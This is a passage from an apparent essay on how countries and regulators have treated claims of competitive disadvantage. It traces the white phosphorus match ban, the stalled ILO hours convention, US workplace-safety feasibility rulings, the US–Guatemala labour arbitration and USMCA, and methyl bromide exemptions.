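The fear of Japan had some basis. In 1908 Japan had 209 match factories with 30,000 workers, and it exported more matches than it used at home, mostly to China, Hong Kong, Singapore, India and Korea. Its rules allowed match paste to contain up to 10 per cent phosphorus. Norway had already lost its East Indies trade in poisonous matches to Japanese competition. But when Chinese buyers boycotted Japanese matches in 1908, European exporters found that non-poisonous matches could sell in China too, where they had assumed only poisonous ones would.

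### Bern, 1905 and 1906

The International Association for Labour Legislation, a private body of reformers and officials based in Basel, pressed for a common rule. In May 1905 delegates from some fifteen European states met at Bern and drew up a ban on white phosphorus matches. A month later the MP Charles Dilke told the House of Commons that the ban was "conditional on the assent of all, and on that of Japan" (Hansard, 1905). The British delegates had abstained on instructions from London.

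Under that condition, any state at the 1905 conference could have blocked the ban by doing nothing, and so could Japan, which did not attend. Japan joined the eventual treaty in 1921 and Hungary in 1925. Portugal, which sent delegates in 1905, does not appear on the list of parties, though it made hardly any matches. If states had accepted the 1905 draft on the same dates, it would never have come into force. This comparison slightly understates the draft's chances, since a government that knows it is the last obstacle comes under more pressure than one whose absence changes nothing.

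When the diplomats met again in September 1906, Japan had not agreed, and the states that were ready went ahead. The convention they signed does not mention Japan. Its full text is in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909). Each state had to ratify by the end of 1908, and the ban would take effect three years after that. A state that joined later had five years from joining. After the first five years, any party could leave on a year's notice.

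Article 1 required the parties to ban the import and sale of white phosphorus matches as well as their manufacture. This largely replaced the condition about Japan. Whatever Japan did, a match-maker in Lyon no longer faced competition from cheaper poisonous matches in French shops, and each country that joined closed another market to the factories that still made them. The import ban did not help exporters competing with Japan in markets such as Shanghai.

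Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty on white phosphorus matches. Most gave up very little, because Denmark, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands already had bans, Germany had passed one in 1903, and Luxembourg had no match factories. Italy, which had more match workers than Sweden, was the exception. It missed the deadline and ratified only in July 1910, so its obligation began in July 1915, when it was already at war.

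### Britain changes its mind

Britain would not sign the white phosphorus treaty in 1906. Herbert Gladstone, the home secretary, told MPs that the government's reasons were too long for an answer in the House (Hansard, 1906) and promised to publish them. He later explained that the government had hoped stricter factory rules would end the disease that white phosphorus caused.

In January 1907 a worker at Moreland's match factory died of necrosis. In the House of Lords that April, an earl asked the government to reconsider the Bern convention, arguing that the existing rules could not prevent the disease (Hansard, 1907). The chief inspector of factories had visited Moreland's and found no breach of the rules, according to the written answer in Hansard's *Death from Phosphorus Poisoning*, so following them was evidently not enough to prevent the death.

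The government tried to tighten the rules but found that this would cost manufacturers a good deal. A ban was simpler and cheaper, provided that it covered imports. Gladstone had reason to want imports covered because, as he confirmed to the Commons in March 1908, Sweden and Norway banned the sale of white phosphorus matches at home but not their manufacture for export (Hansard, 1908).

The patents remained a problem, because a few companies held the rights to the sesquisulphide process and a ban would have given them control of the trade. Gladstone got them to promise to let other manufacturers use the process for a nominal fee. Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* records him telling the House this. His critics in the debate worried about a match trust and about small shopkeepers. One MP had a telegram from a Peterborough grocer with three years' stock of the old matches.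 Aretas Akers-Douglas, who had been home secretary in 1905, asked whether Japan had agreed to the convention and what the United States would do. He got no answer, and the House passed the bill the same day.

The Act banned manufacture and import from January 1910 and sale from 1911. Britain joined the convention on 28 December 1908, three days before the deadline for ratification. Because it hadn't signed the convention, it was bound only from December 1913, almost four years after its own ban on manufacture and import began.

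### The American tax

As with child labour, no American state wanted to drive factories across its border by acting first, and lawyers thought Congress could not regulate manufacturing directly. Andrews found that the manufacturers were ready to accept a ban. The Diamond Match Company, which held the American patent, had offered in writing to share it with competitors on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus, and two other large firms said they would welcome a uniform law. In 1911 Diamond gave up the patent altogether.

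In April 1912 Congress used its power to tax to put two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, enough to make them unsaleable. The same law banned their import and export. The tax survived, unlike the later one on child labour. The United States never joined the Bern convention.

The American ban also covered exports. Sweden had let its manufacturers keep making white phosphorus matches for export, and American firms could have asked for the same exemption. They had little reason to, because the substitute cost less than 5 per cent more and its patent was open to everyone.

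### How the ban reached Japan

Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists when each state joined. Spain joined in 1909, South Africa in 1910, and Norway and Canada in 1914. The war then stopped new accessions for five years. In 1919 the ILO's first conference, in Washington, recommended that all its members join, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) described the recommendation as "a great fillip". Australia and India joined in December 1919, Sweden in April 1920, Japan in October 1921 and China in December 1923.

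India had been one of Japan's main customers for matches, and by joining the treaty it committed to closing its market to white phosphorus matches by the end of 1924. Japan joined after India had made this commitment, and two years before China did. That order fits the idea that import bans spread the rule. But Japan also had diplomatic reasons to join, because it was a leading member of the new ILO, which had just asked all its members to do so, and the dates don't show how much each reason mattered.

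### The convention of 1919

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles created the ILO, and the opening of its labour section gives fear of competition as one of the reasons: "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to others that want to improve theirs. The founders also wanted to meet the demands of trade unions and contain Bolshevism, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

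The International Labour Organisation's first convention, the *International Labor Convention (No. 1) Limiting the Hours of Work* (1919), limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It came into force once two members had ratified it, and then bound each member that ratified. Those members could not leave for ten years.

Several countries got easier terms. Japan could work adults 57 hours a week, or 60 in raw silk, although children under fifteen and underground miners were limited to 48. In India the limit was 60 hours, and it covered only factories already under the factory acts, mines and some railway work. The convention did not apply to China, Persia or Siam, which were to be considered at a later conference. Greece could delay applying the convention until 1923 or 1924 in many trades, including foundries, macaroni and artificial flowers, and Romania could delay until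 1924.

These concessions resembled hardship waivers. The peace treaty required the conference to make allowances for countries with a difficult climate or undeveloped industry, and a country did not have to show that its rivals had laxer rules. But the concessions allowed mills in Japan and India, the competitors Lancashire cotton spinners feared most, to run nine or twelve hours a week longer than mills in Lancashire.

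The concessions brought quick results in the smaller countries. Greece ratified first, in November 1920, and Romania's ratification in June 1921 brought the convention into force. India followed in July. All three had special terms. Japan never ratified, even though the convention allowed it a 57-hour week. It had accepted other labour treaties by March 1924, including the one on children's work in farming, according to the official list in Hansard's *International Labour Conventions*.

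Article 14, the convention's only clause for suspending it altogether, let a government do so in a war or another emergency that endangered national safety. Lost trade was not a ground for suspension, so governments that wanted protection from laxer rivals had to get it when they ratified.

### Ratifying on condition

Austria and Italy ratified the eight-hour convention in 1924 on condition that a list of other industrial states, including Britain, France and Germany, did the same. Latvia ratified in 1925 on condition that several of the main industrial countries did too. France's 1927 ratification was to take effect once Britain and Germany had both ratified. Spain's, in 1929, depended on ratification by Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

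These conditions were compatible, although they looked like a deadlock. If Britain and Germany had ratified without conditions, France's ratification would have taken effect at once. Italy's might then have followed, and after it Spain's. Britain's refusal therefore held back several other countries and left French workers with less legal protection.

Britain's reasons were partly technical. Most British workers already had a week of 47 or 48 hours, which their unions had won in 1919, but by agreement with employers rather than by law. The railwaymen's agreement was hard to fit into the convention because it treated Sunday work as extra, outside the normal week. Ministers also argued that British courts would apply the text strictly while other countries read it loosely.

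Arthur Steel-Maitland, the British minister of labour, invited his counterparts from Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to London in March 1926 to agree on what the convention meant. They settled most of the disputed points. The most important for exemptions was Article 14, which they agreed let a government suspend the convention only in a crisis grave enough to threaten the life of the nation. A slump in particular industries did not qualify. The five competing countries thus agreed not to suspend the convention simply to regain lost trade.

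Belgium ratified that September, without conditions, though it sold to the same customers as Germany and Britain. The British government still declined, and in 1928 it asked the ILO to revise the convention. The Labour government that took office in 1929 promised to ratify and introduced a bill, which never passed.

The next table counts the states that had joined each treaty by the end of the year.

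| Year | White phosphorus | Hours, without conditions | Hours, on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 12 | | |
| 1921 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 1924 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| 1929 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| 1935 | 32 | 18 | 4 |

Spain dropped its condition in 1931. The British parliament's treaty database still lists Austria, France and Italy as parties to the *Convention concerning Limiting hours of work in industrial undertakings*, although they were waiting for Britain and Germany to ratify it and neither did.

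A conditional ratification commits a government to very little if it doesn't expect the others to act. Italy, the clearest example, ratified conditionally in October 1924. In June 1926, three months after the London meeting, Mussolini's government let employers add a ninth hour to the working day. Its ratification didn't prevent this, because the condition had not been met. France's case is more sympathetic, since it had passed its own eight-hour law in 1919 and wanted its neighbours to bear the same cost.

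### Why one ban spread and the other treaty stalled

Banning white phosphorus and adopting the eight-hour day may have raised unit costs by similar amounts. Replacing white phosphorus added less than 5 per cent to the cost of a match. Cutting the week from 54 hours to 48 at the same weekly wage raised the cost of each hour of labour by 12.5 per cent. If wages were 40 per cent of production costs, this would raise the cost of a product by 5 per cent, or by less if rested workers got more done in an hour. The total cost to each country was certainly very different, because the phosphorus ban affected a few factories and the eight-hour day affected nearly all of them.

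Most of western Europe had also taken on the cost of the shorter week before any country ratified the convention. France and Germany had eight-hour laws by 1919, and British unions had agreements for shorter hours. Ratification would have barred these countries from returning to longer hours for at least ten years. Germany, which had not ratified, allowed working days of up to ten hours in December 1923. Employers who regretted the concessions of 1919 opposed a treaty that would make them hard to reverse.

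The ban on white phosphorus was a relief to British match-makers once they had the patents for a substitute, because the alternative was a set of expensive rules on ventilation and dentistry. The hours convention gave employers no comparable relief.

Ease of inspection explains more of the difference between the two treaties. A customs officer could have a match tested for white phosphorus and stop it at the port, but goods showed no sign of the long hours or child labour used to make them. The hours convention required employers to post working hours and record overtime, but only an inspector inside the factory could check either. It also allowed a good deal of variation, since governments set the maximum for overtime themselves and plants that ran round the clock could average 56 hours a week. A British minister who doubted that other countries would comply had some reason to, and the five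 ministers met in London because they disagreed about what compliance required.

Customs officers could check matches for white phosphorus, but they could not tell from goods how many hours the workers had worked. The countries that banned white phosphorus could go ahead without Japan, because their import bans protected them at home and reduced the market for any country that stayed out. The hours convention gave its members no way to shut out goods from mills with longer hours. Governments that wanted protection from those mills could only make their own commitment conditional on their rivals joining, which did not protect them if the rivals stayed out.

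The number of countries that had to agree was small for both treaties, even though the match trade had only one feared rival and the hours convention covered every industry in every industrial country. France made its ratification of the hours convention conditional on just two other countries, but one of them didn't want the rule, and France could not get round its opposition. The match treaty was in the same position with Japan in 1905, until the other states found that they could do without Japan.

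The short, severe slump of 1920 and 1921 is a more likely cause of the stalemate than the Depression. It began within months of the Washington conference and put more than two million British workers out of a job. The fear of revolution that had made governments generous in 1919 was also fading. By the time the Depression began in 1929, Britain had been refusing to ratify the convention for years, and Germany had already loosened its own eight-hour law, in 1923.

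Ratifications came faster in the Depression than before it. Eight new countries accepted the hours convention between 1930 and 1935, all without conditions. Six were Latin American: Colombia, Uruguay, Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Cuba. They lived mainly by exporting coffee, sugar, meat and grain, and the convention didn't cover farm work. Few of their factories sold abroad, so they had no foreign rival to wait for.

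## Rules that do not accept competitive disadvantage as a defence

When the United States Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it treated competition from lax employers as a reason to act, whereas the governments that ratified the eight-hour convention conditionally had treated lax rivals as a reason to wait. In a report that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, the Senate committee considering the bill complained that careless employers too often undercut careful ones, and that many firms could not pay for safety and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". An exemption for any firm whose rivals spent less on safety would have brought this problem back.

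Trade agreements have tried to apply the same reasoning between countries through non-derogation clauses, in which governments promise not to weaken or waive their own standards to gain trade or investment. These clauses have been harder to enforce, partly because a complaining government may have to prove that a lapse gave someone an advantage.

### Asbestos and the firm that lagged behind

The 1970 Act requires the secretary of labor to set the toxic-substance standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". Congress did not define "feasible", so the courts had to decide whether a standard could be infeasible because it cost too much.

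Elsewhere, the Act lets an employer who can't get equipment or staff in time ask for an extension of up to a year, renewable twice, but the House and Senate negotiators specified that economic hardship would not qualify. Small firms could instead apply for government loans to help pay for the safeguards, which they still had to provide.

In 1972 the US secretary of labor limited asbestos dust to five fibres per millilitre of air and gave employers until July 1976 to reduce it to two. The government's research institute had recommended allowing only two years to reach the lower limit, so the unions sued, arguing that the secretary had no right to consider cost. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that he could, because a prohibitively expensive standard is not feasible in any ordinary sense of the word. But the court held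 that a standard could still be feasible if it reduced profits, or even if it bankrupted a firm that had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers and could not catch up in time.

The court was more sympathetic when the difficulties affected a whole industry. If only a few leading firms could comply quickly, an immediate rule might let them take over the market, which might justify a delay. The secretary could also consider whether a standard would leave an industry unable to compete with imports or substitute products, but foreign competition mattered only through its effect on the industry as a whole.

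The court also told the secretary to justify or reconsider the single deadline. He had given all industries four years to meet the two-fibre limit, though some could apparently have met it almost at once. In the court's view, separate deadlines would cause a problem only if the industries competed with one another.

### Lead smelters and battery makers

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces federal workplace safety standards, cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Unions and manufacturers sued. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit turned its remarks of 1974 into a test. OSHA had to make a reasonable estimate of the costs and show that they probably would not "threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A standard could pass even if it was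 a disaster for some marginal firms.

Four companies smelted lead from ore in the United States, and they competed with scrap recyclers and foreign suppliers. OSHA estimated that meeting an interim limit of 100 micrograms would cost them between $32 million and $47.2 million in equipment, or 0.4 to 0.6 cents per pound of lead. It expected them to recover this by raising the price by a cent, since battery makers had to buy lead anyway and world demand was growing. One of the smelting companies, ASARCO, said it was in financial danger. OSHA replied that ASARCO had just committed nearly $90 million to environmental controls at two smelters, which would add 6.2 cents a pound to its costs, so it evidently expected to recover such sums.

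The court accepted this, although OSHA had not estimated the further cost of getting from 100 micrograms to 50. The smelters had ten years to make that reduction with technology that was partly still in the laboratory, and the court thought any cost estimate would have been a guess.

The scrap recyclers argued competitive disadvantage most directly. Their interim cost was about 1.3 cents a pound, more than twice the ore smelters', and the rule itself added to their disadvantage by requiring them to reach the final limit in five years instead of ten. The court conceded that the recyclers might "remain at some competitive disadvantage" but upheld their deadline. About half of what they made was a harder alloy that the ore smelters hardly produced, and much of the rest went to battery companies that owned the recycling plants. The disadvantage was probably real, but it was not a defence because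 it would not destroy the industry.

The court's treatment of battery makers shows how little the test protects small firms. Seven companies made 90 per cent of American batteries, and consultants predicted that the standard would close most of the others. The court reasoned that even then, at least 30 of the 138 firms would survive and the big companies' market share would rise only slightly. An already concentrated industry can therefore lose most of its small firms without a change in its competitive structure. Imports were insignificant, so the remaining companies could pass on the cost. Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA, had told a steelworkers' conference that society should be willing to pay a dollar more for a battery to keep workers alive. OSHA's analysis used an industry estimate that the price would rise by $1.75.

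The test also let an individual firm argue, when OSHA cited it for a violation, that it could not get some operation down to 50 micrograms, though the firm had to prove this. Even if it succeeded, it still had to install whatever controls would work and give its workers respirators for the remaining exposure, which is more than most exemptions require.

The court sent the standard back to OSHA for several industries, including brass foundries and pigment makers, because the agency had offered too little evidence that those industries could meet it. When six industries challenged OSHA's new findings, the D.C. Circuit (1991) upheld all of the findings except the one that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford the standard.

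### Cotton dust and the price of American cloth

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which leaves textile workers short of breath. OSHA's 1978 standard limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn, with looser limits for weaving and other work. The industry had proposed 500 for yarn. At that level, about a quarter of the workers would have had at least a mild form of the disease, compared with the 13 per cent OSHA expected at 200.

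In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected the manufacturers' argument that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between a standard's benefits and its costs. It read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and reasoned that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

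OSHA estimated that the standard would cost $656.5 million. Its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had put the cost of a stricter draft, which also covered cotton gins, at $2.7 billion. The industry said that the standard would cost $2.5 billion and price American textiles out of the world market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling*. Part of the gap arose because the mills had withheld details OSHA needed for a closer estimate, and the justices declined to fault the agency for a rough figure in those circumstances.

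But the choice of estimate mattered less than one might expect from the argument over it, because the Research Triangle Institute had concluded that even a cost of $2.7 billion would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole. It expected Americans to buy 1.68 per cent less cotton yarn and smaller mills to have trouble borrowing. It argued that a small rise in American prices would make little difference to foreign competition because trade agreements already restricted textile imports. These agreements gave the mills some of the protection at home that import bans had given match-makers in Bern's member countries, but they did nothing for the mills' exports.

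The justices did not decide whether a standard could be feasible if it threatened the long-term profitability and competitiveness of an entire industry. A firm that wants to plead foreign competition under the Act would have to make that case for its whole industry.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that mills had met the limit for much less than predicted, largely by buying faster machines that were easier to keep clean. Many of them closed anyway in the following years, as the United States phased out its import quotas and the mills had to compete with foreign factories that paid a fraction of their wages.

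### Promises between governments

An American mill can't object to the dust standard on the ground that a mill in the next state ignores it, because the same standard binds both. But the standard doesn't apply to factories in other countries. Article 1114 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, was an early attempt to fill this gap. Canada, Mexico and the United States agreed that it was inappropriate to attract investment by relaxing health, safety or environmental measures, and that a country "should not" do it. Under the article, a government that suspected another of doing so could only ask for consultations. A side agreement on labour included an arbitration procedure, but no complaint ever reached arbitration.

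The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) went further. In its labour chapter, each government promised to "strive to ensure" that it did not weaken its labour laws to encourage trade or investment. Each also promised not to fail to enforce those laws, through "sustained or recurring" conduct, "in a manner affecting trade" between the members. Only breaches of the enforcement promise could go to an arbitration panel. This was sensible if, as some of the race studies suggest, governments compete more by easing enforcement than by changing the law. The penalty for a breach was at most about $15 million a year, paid into a fund for improving labour conditions.

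### United States v. Guatemala

American and Guatemalan unions complained about Guatemala in 2008, and the United States asked for a panel in August 2011. The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel, in *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), considered two main claims. The first was that the government had let employers ignore Guatemalan court orders to reinstate and compensate workers sacked for union activity. The second was that labour inspectors had not inspected properly or imposed penalties. The panel dismissed a further claim, about union registration, because the United States had not included it in its original request.

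The claim about court orders concerned eight companies: four in shipping and ports (ITM, NEPORSA, ODIVESA and RTM), three clothing makers (Fribo, Alianza and Avandia), and Solesa. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws at all eight, with respect to 74 workers. The evidence on inspections concerned coffee farms and two garment factories, Koa Modas and Fribo, and the panel did not find enough failures to amount to a course of inaction.

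The United States therefore still had to show that the failures to enforce court orders had affected trade. Guatemala argued that this required proof of a change in prices or trade volume, and that the effect had to reach trade among all seven countries in the agreement. The second requirement would have made the promise almost impossible to break.

The panel rejected both arguments. An employer that saves money by ignoring the law may keep the savings as profit and leave its prices unchanged. If its prices do change, the cause may be the exchange rate or the cost of cloth. If factories in a neighbouring country respond by cutting their own wages, all the factories may keep the same customers. Trade statistics would then show no change, although such wage cuts are how a race to the bottom is supposed to work.

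The panel also rejected the broad American reading, which relied on trade cases where "affecting" covered anything that might alter the conditions of competition. It ruled that a failure to enforce affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the countries. The panel therefore asked whether the employer exported to another member country in a competitive market or competed with imports from one, how the failure had affected the employer, and whether those effects were enough to give the employer an advantage.

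The test was fairly generous to the United States, which did not need the employer's accounts or a precise figure. The panel could infer an advantage from the likely consequences of a failure. Neither the employer's size nor the government's intentions mattered. But some failures would be too brief, too local or too small to count.

Even so, the panel found a competitive advantage at only one company, Avandia. The United States lost because a single company's case did not amount to a sustained or recurring course of action affecting trade.

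A hypothetical example shows why the proof was so hard. Suppose a garment factory employs 1,000 people at $300 a month. It sacks ten organisers and ignores an order to take them back, which saves it $72,000 in back pay over two years. That is 1 per cent of its payroll and probably too little to win an order. If the sackings also frighten the other workers out of forming a union that would have won them a 5 per cent raise, the factory saves $360,000 over the same period, five times as much. But this larger saving has to be inferred, because the union was never formed, and the panel was willing to infer it only where the record was strong.

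The result surprised many labour and human rights advocates, according to Brooks in *Enforcement of labor standards in trade agreements*. The US trade representative's office said the panel had wrongly concluded that the labour violations did not affect trade. Democrats in Congress and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, saw the result as proof that labour chapters did not work, as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect trade*. *Trade and Labour Linkages and the US–Guatemala Panel Report* describes the panel's interpretation as relatively narrow. It was narrower than the American one, but having to prove an advantage company by company hurt the US case more. The 74 workers had already won in their own courts, but whether they got a remedy under the treaty depended on how their employers' costs compared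 with those of other firms.

### What the United States changed

The panel had remarked that if the governments had wanted to cover every sustained failure in a trading sector, they could easily have used clearer language. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, uses clearer language. Under its labour chapter, a failure to enforce counts as affecting trade or investment if it involves a person or industry whose product is traded or competes with another member's products. Panels must also presume that a failure affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. Gramajo, a lawyer writing in *Influence on the new USMCA Free Trade Agreement of the arbitral award*, links this reversal of the burden of proof to the Guatemala case.

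The promise not to weaken labour laws also became binding. Governments "shall" not waive or derogate from laws protecting certain basic rights if doing so affects trade or investment, whereas CAFTA-DR had only asked them to strive not to.

The other big change was a rapid-response mechanism for individual workplaces. If workers at a Mexican factory that exports, or competes with imports, lose their right to organise or bargain collectively, the United States can ask Mexico to investigate. If the violation continues, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from that factory's goods, and it can refuse entry to goods from repeat offenders. It does not have to show that the employer gained an advantage. Mexico, by contrast, can use the mechanism against an American workplace only where a court has already enforced an order of the US labour board. The mechanism covers only union rights,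 so a complaint about dust or working hours must go through the slower general procedure.

The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors pickup plant in Silao, where officials had found irregularities in a vote on the union contract. The workers voted the contract down that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and won a raise of 8.5 per cent three months later. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than thirty times, and most cases ended in an agreed remedy without a panel. The first panel ruled in April 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over a dispute at the San Martín mine dating back to a 2007 strike.

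By then, no government had taken another to a panel under the general labour chapter, so nobody had tested the presumption about trade. According to *Fit for Purpose*, the Guatemala panel's definition still matters because many other trade agreements use similar wording.

### Proving the reverse

A firm or government that invokes a competitive-disadvantage exemption has to prove that a rival's lighter rule has put it behind, the reverse of what the United States tried to prove. Part of this is easier, because the applicant can use its own accounts to show what the safeguard costs. But it also has a motive to exaggerate that cost. OSHA found that the industry-based estimates for lead included the cost of meeting older rules the companies should already have been obeying.

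The rest of the case is at least as hard to prove as it was for the United States. The applicant needs evidence of its rival's conduct, but the Guatemala panel could not compel anyone to disclose costs, and a trade ministry can't compel a foreign competitor to do so either. A weaker limit in foreign law isn't enough proof, because a factory may do better than its law requires, just as Guatemalan factories did worse.

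Lost sales are also weak evidence. The panel refused to require evidence of prices or trade flows because too many other things affect them, and the same objection applies to a company that blames a safety rule for a bad year. An applicant that relies on its sales should have to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of wages, currencies and its own mistakes. The cotton mills closed years after they had met the dust standard at a modest cost, but someone could easily mistake the standard for the cause.

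The panel's threshold would also be a poor one for exemptions. The panel required some advantage, however small, because it was deciding whether a government had neglected its own law. Almost every safeguard costs something, so almost any firm with a less strictly regulated rival could show some disadvantage and be excused. The feasibility test depends on whether the industry can survive. The recyclers' admitted handicap did not meet that test, so few pleas of competitive disadvantage would.

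## Methyl bromide: exemptions from a pesticide ban

The governments that banned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil, set a test for exemptions that was easier to pass than the one American courts used for workplace standards. The courts asked whether a whole industry could survive the cost. The governments asked whether particular growers had a workable substitute and whether losing the gas would disrupt a market. The ban took effect in 2005 in rich countries and in 2015 in developing ones. American strawberry and tomato growers complained that this favoured their Mexican rivals, and the United States obtained exemptions through 2016, each year's smaller than the last. A separate exemption for fumigating traded goods has no limit, and countries still use about 8,000 tonnes a year under it.

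### The gas and the two timetables

Growers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill insects, worms, fungi and weeds. *Effect of a Differentially Applied Environmental Regulation on Agricultural Trade Patterns*, by Lynch, Malcolm and Zilberman, reports that between 30 and 85 per cent of it then escapes into the air. Some reaches the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which shields the ground from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A kilogram of methyl bromide destroys 0.38 to 0.60 times as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

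The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that ended most use of CFCs, has covered methyl bromide since 1992. In 1997 its members settled the timetables for phasing it out. Rich countries had to cut their production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) to 30 per cent of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 2005. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2002 at the average for 1995 to 1998, cut them by a fifth in 2005 and end them in 2015.

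American law had been stricter than the treaty. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out any chemical with at least a fifth of CFC-11's effect on ozone, so the agency had set a ban on methyl bromide for 2001. At the time, Mexico had no limit. In 1998 Congress moved the date to 2005 and forbade the EPA to go faster than the treaty. American growers had won this postponement before anyone applied for an exemption.

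### What the growers feared

The remaining gap of ten years mattered most in Florida. VanSickle's *Enforcement of Regulations Under Trade Agreements* reports that Florida and Mexico together supplied more than 95 per cent of the fresh winter vegetables sold in the United States and Canada. Mexican tomato growers could keep fumigating until 2015, while their competitors in Florida had to stop in 2005. California used nearly half of its methyl bromide on strawberries, and growers there also feared losing the market for frozen berries to China.

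The phase-out dates made Mexico's advantage look larger than it was. Mexico's limit for all crops was 1,885 tonnes and fell to about 1,500 in 2005. The American exemption that year was more than six times as large. Mexican growers had never used the gas widely except on strawberries in Baja California.

Lynch and colleagues describe three possible outcomes when one country bans a pesticide and its neighbour doesn't. Production could move to the neighbour and increase pesticide use there, which is leakage. It could move to growers who don't use the pesticide, which would hurt domestic farmers but help the ozone layer. Or it might not move, and consumers would pay more for a smaller crop. Their model covered the main crops and regions, allowed for differences in soil, climate and pests, and predicted that Mexico would not dramatically increase its use of methyl bromide. This result weakens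 the argument that an American ban would have been futile, since it would still have protected the ozone layer. It doesn't rebut the argument that a ban would ruin American growers, because a Florida grower can go bankrupt competing with a Mexican farm that doesn't need methyl bromide.

### How a grower got an exemption

The tests are in UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, which the Protocol's members adopted in 1997 under the United Nations Environment Programme. A use counted as critical only if the government applying for it determined two things:

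1. Going without methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption".
2. The user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment and suited the crop and the local circumstances.

Even then, members were to permit new production of methyl bromide only if users had taken every feasible step to reduce use and leaks, existing stocks could not meet the need, and someone was working on substitutes.

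The decision does not mention foreign rivals. They became a factor because it leaves "market disruption" undefined, so a government could count sales lost to Mexico as a disruption. The members asked their technical experts to review the other tests but not this one, so each applicant government judged it alone. Growing strawberries could not have met the test for CFC exemptions, which had required that the use be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, as Gareau (2010) points out in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*.

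The United States took almost two years to get its 2005 exemptions approved. In May 2002 the EPA invited growers to apply, and its biologists and economists reviewed the applications. In February 2003 the United States asked the Protocol's members for about 10,000 tonnes to cover sixteen uses. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee and its parent, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), then examined the request. The members could not agree in November 2003, so they held an extra meeting in March 2004 and approved 8,942 tonnes. A later meeting raised this to 9,553.

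Approvals lapsed, and each new application started from a lower figure. The committee used the last approved amount as its baseline and could recommend less than a government requested. The members had also agreed that no country should increase its use except in unforeseen circumstances.

### The stockpile

Companies had stockpiled methyl bromide before the ban, and the members wanted growers to use these stocks first. Of the 8,942 tonnes approved for the United States, 7,659 could be new production or imports, and the other 1,283 were to come from stocks. The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply and also let growers without an exemption buy from the stocks. It refused to publish the size of the stockpile while companies were suing to keep it secret.

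The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new supply for 2005 would eventually cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The case went to the D.C. Circuit, which had also decided the asbestos and lead cases. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the judges thought the stockpile was probably at least as large as the whole exemption, but they did not decide whether the EPA had broken the members' conditions. They held that those conditions were not American law, because the Senate had ratified a treaty that left exemptions to be agreed later, and the later agreements were political commitments that governments could enforce only by negotiation. The other members had met after the EPA's rule took effect and had not complained about it. The same court rejected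 a challenge to the 2007 exemption in January 2008 (ELR, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, 2008).

A few weeks after the 2006 ruling, the EPA published figures showing that American companies had held stocks of 12,994 tonnes for 2004 and 9,974 for 2005. Both amounts exceeded the entire exemption. Strictly applied, the stocks test might have left no room for new production in 2005. The country with the largest exemption had in effect treated the condition that most directly limited new production as optional. The EPA argued that the treaty did not require anyone to exhaust the stocks first, and that private owners had no duty to sell to growers with exemptions.

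### From 9,553 tonnes to none

The table lists the critical-use exemptions members approved, in tonnes, as recorded in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | United States | European Union | All rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 16,050 | |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 9,161 | |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 5,255 | |
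| 2011 | 2,055 | 0 | 2,343 | |
| 2013 | 562 | 0 | 611 | |
| 2015 | 377 | 0 | 412 | 333 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 270 | 388 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 255 |

The ban changed very little in its first year, 2005. The American exemption that year was about 37 per cent of the country's 1991 baseline of roughly 25,500 tonnes. Under the previous limit of 30 per cent, Americans could produce and import about 7,660 tonnes a year, and the members allowed them 7,659 tonnes of new supply under the exemption.

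American exemptions totaled about 41,900 tonnes over twelve years, or about twenty months' use at the 1991 rate. The figures exclude what growers without exemptions bought from the stockpile, so TEAP warns that the yearly declines do not prove that farmers had switched to alternatives.

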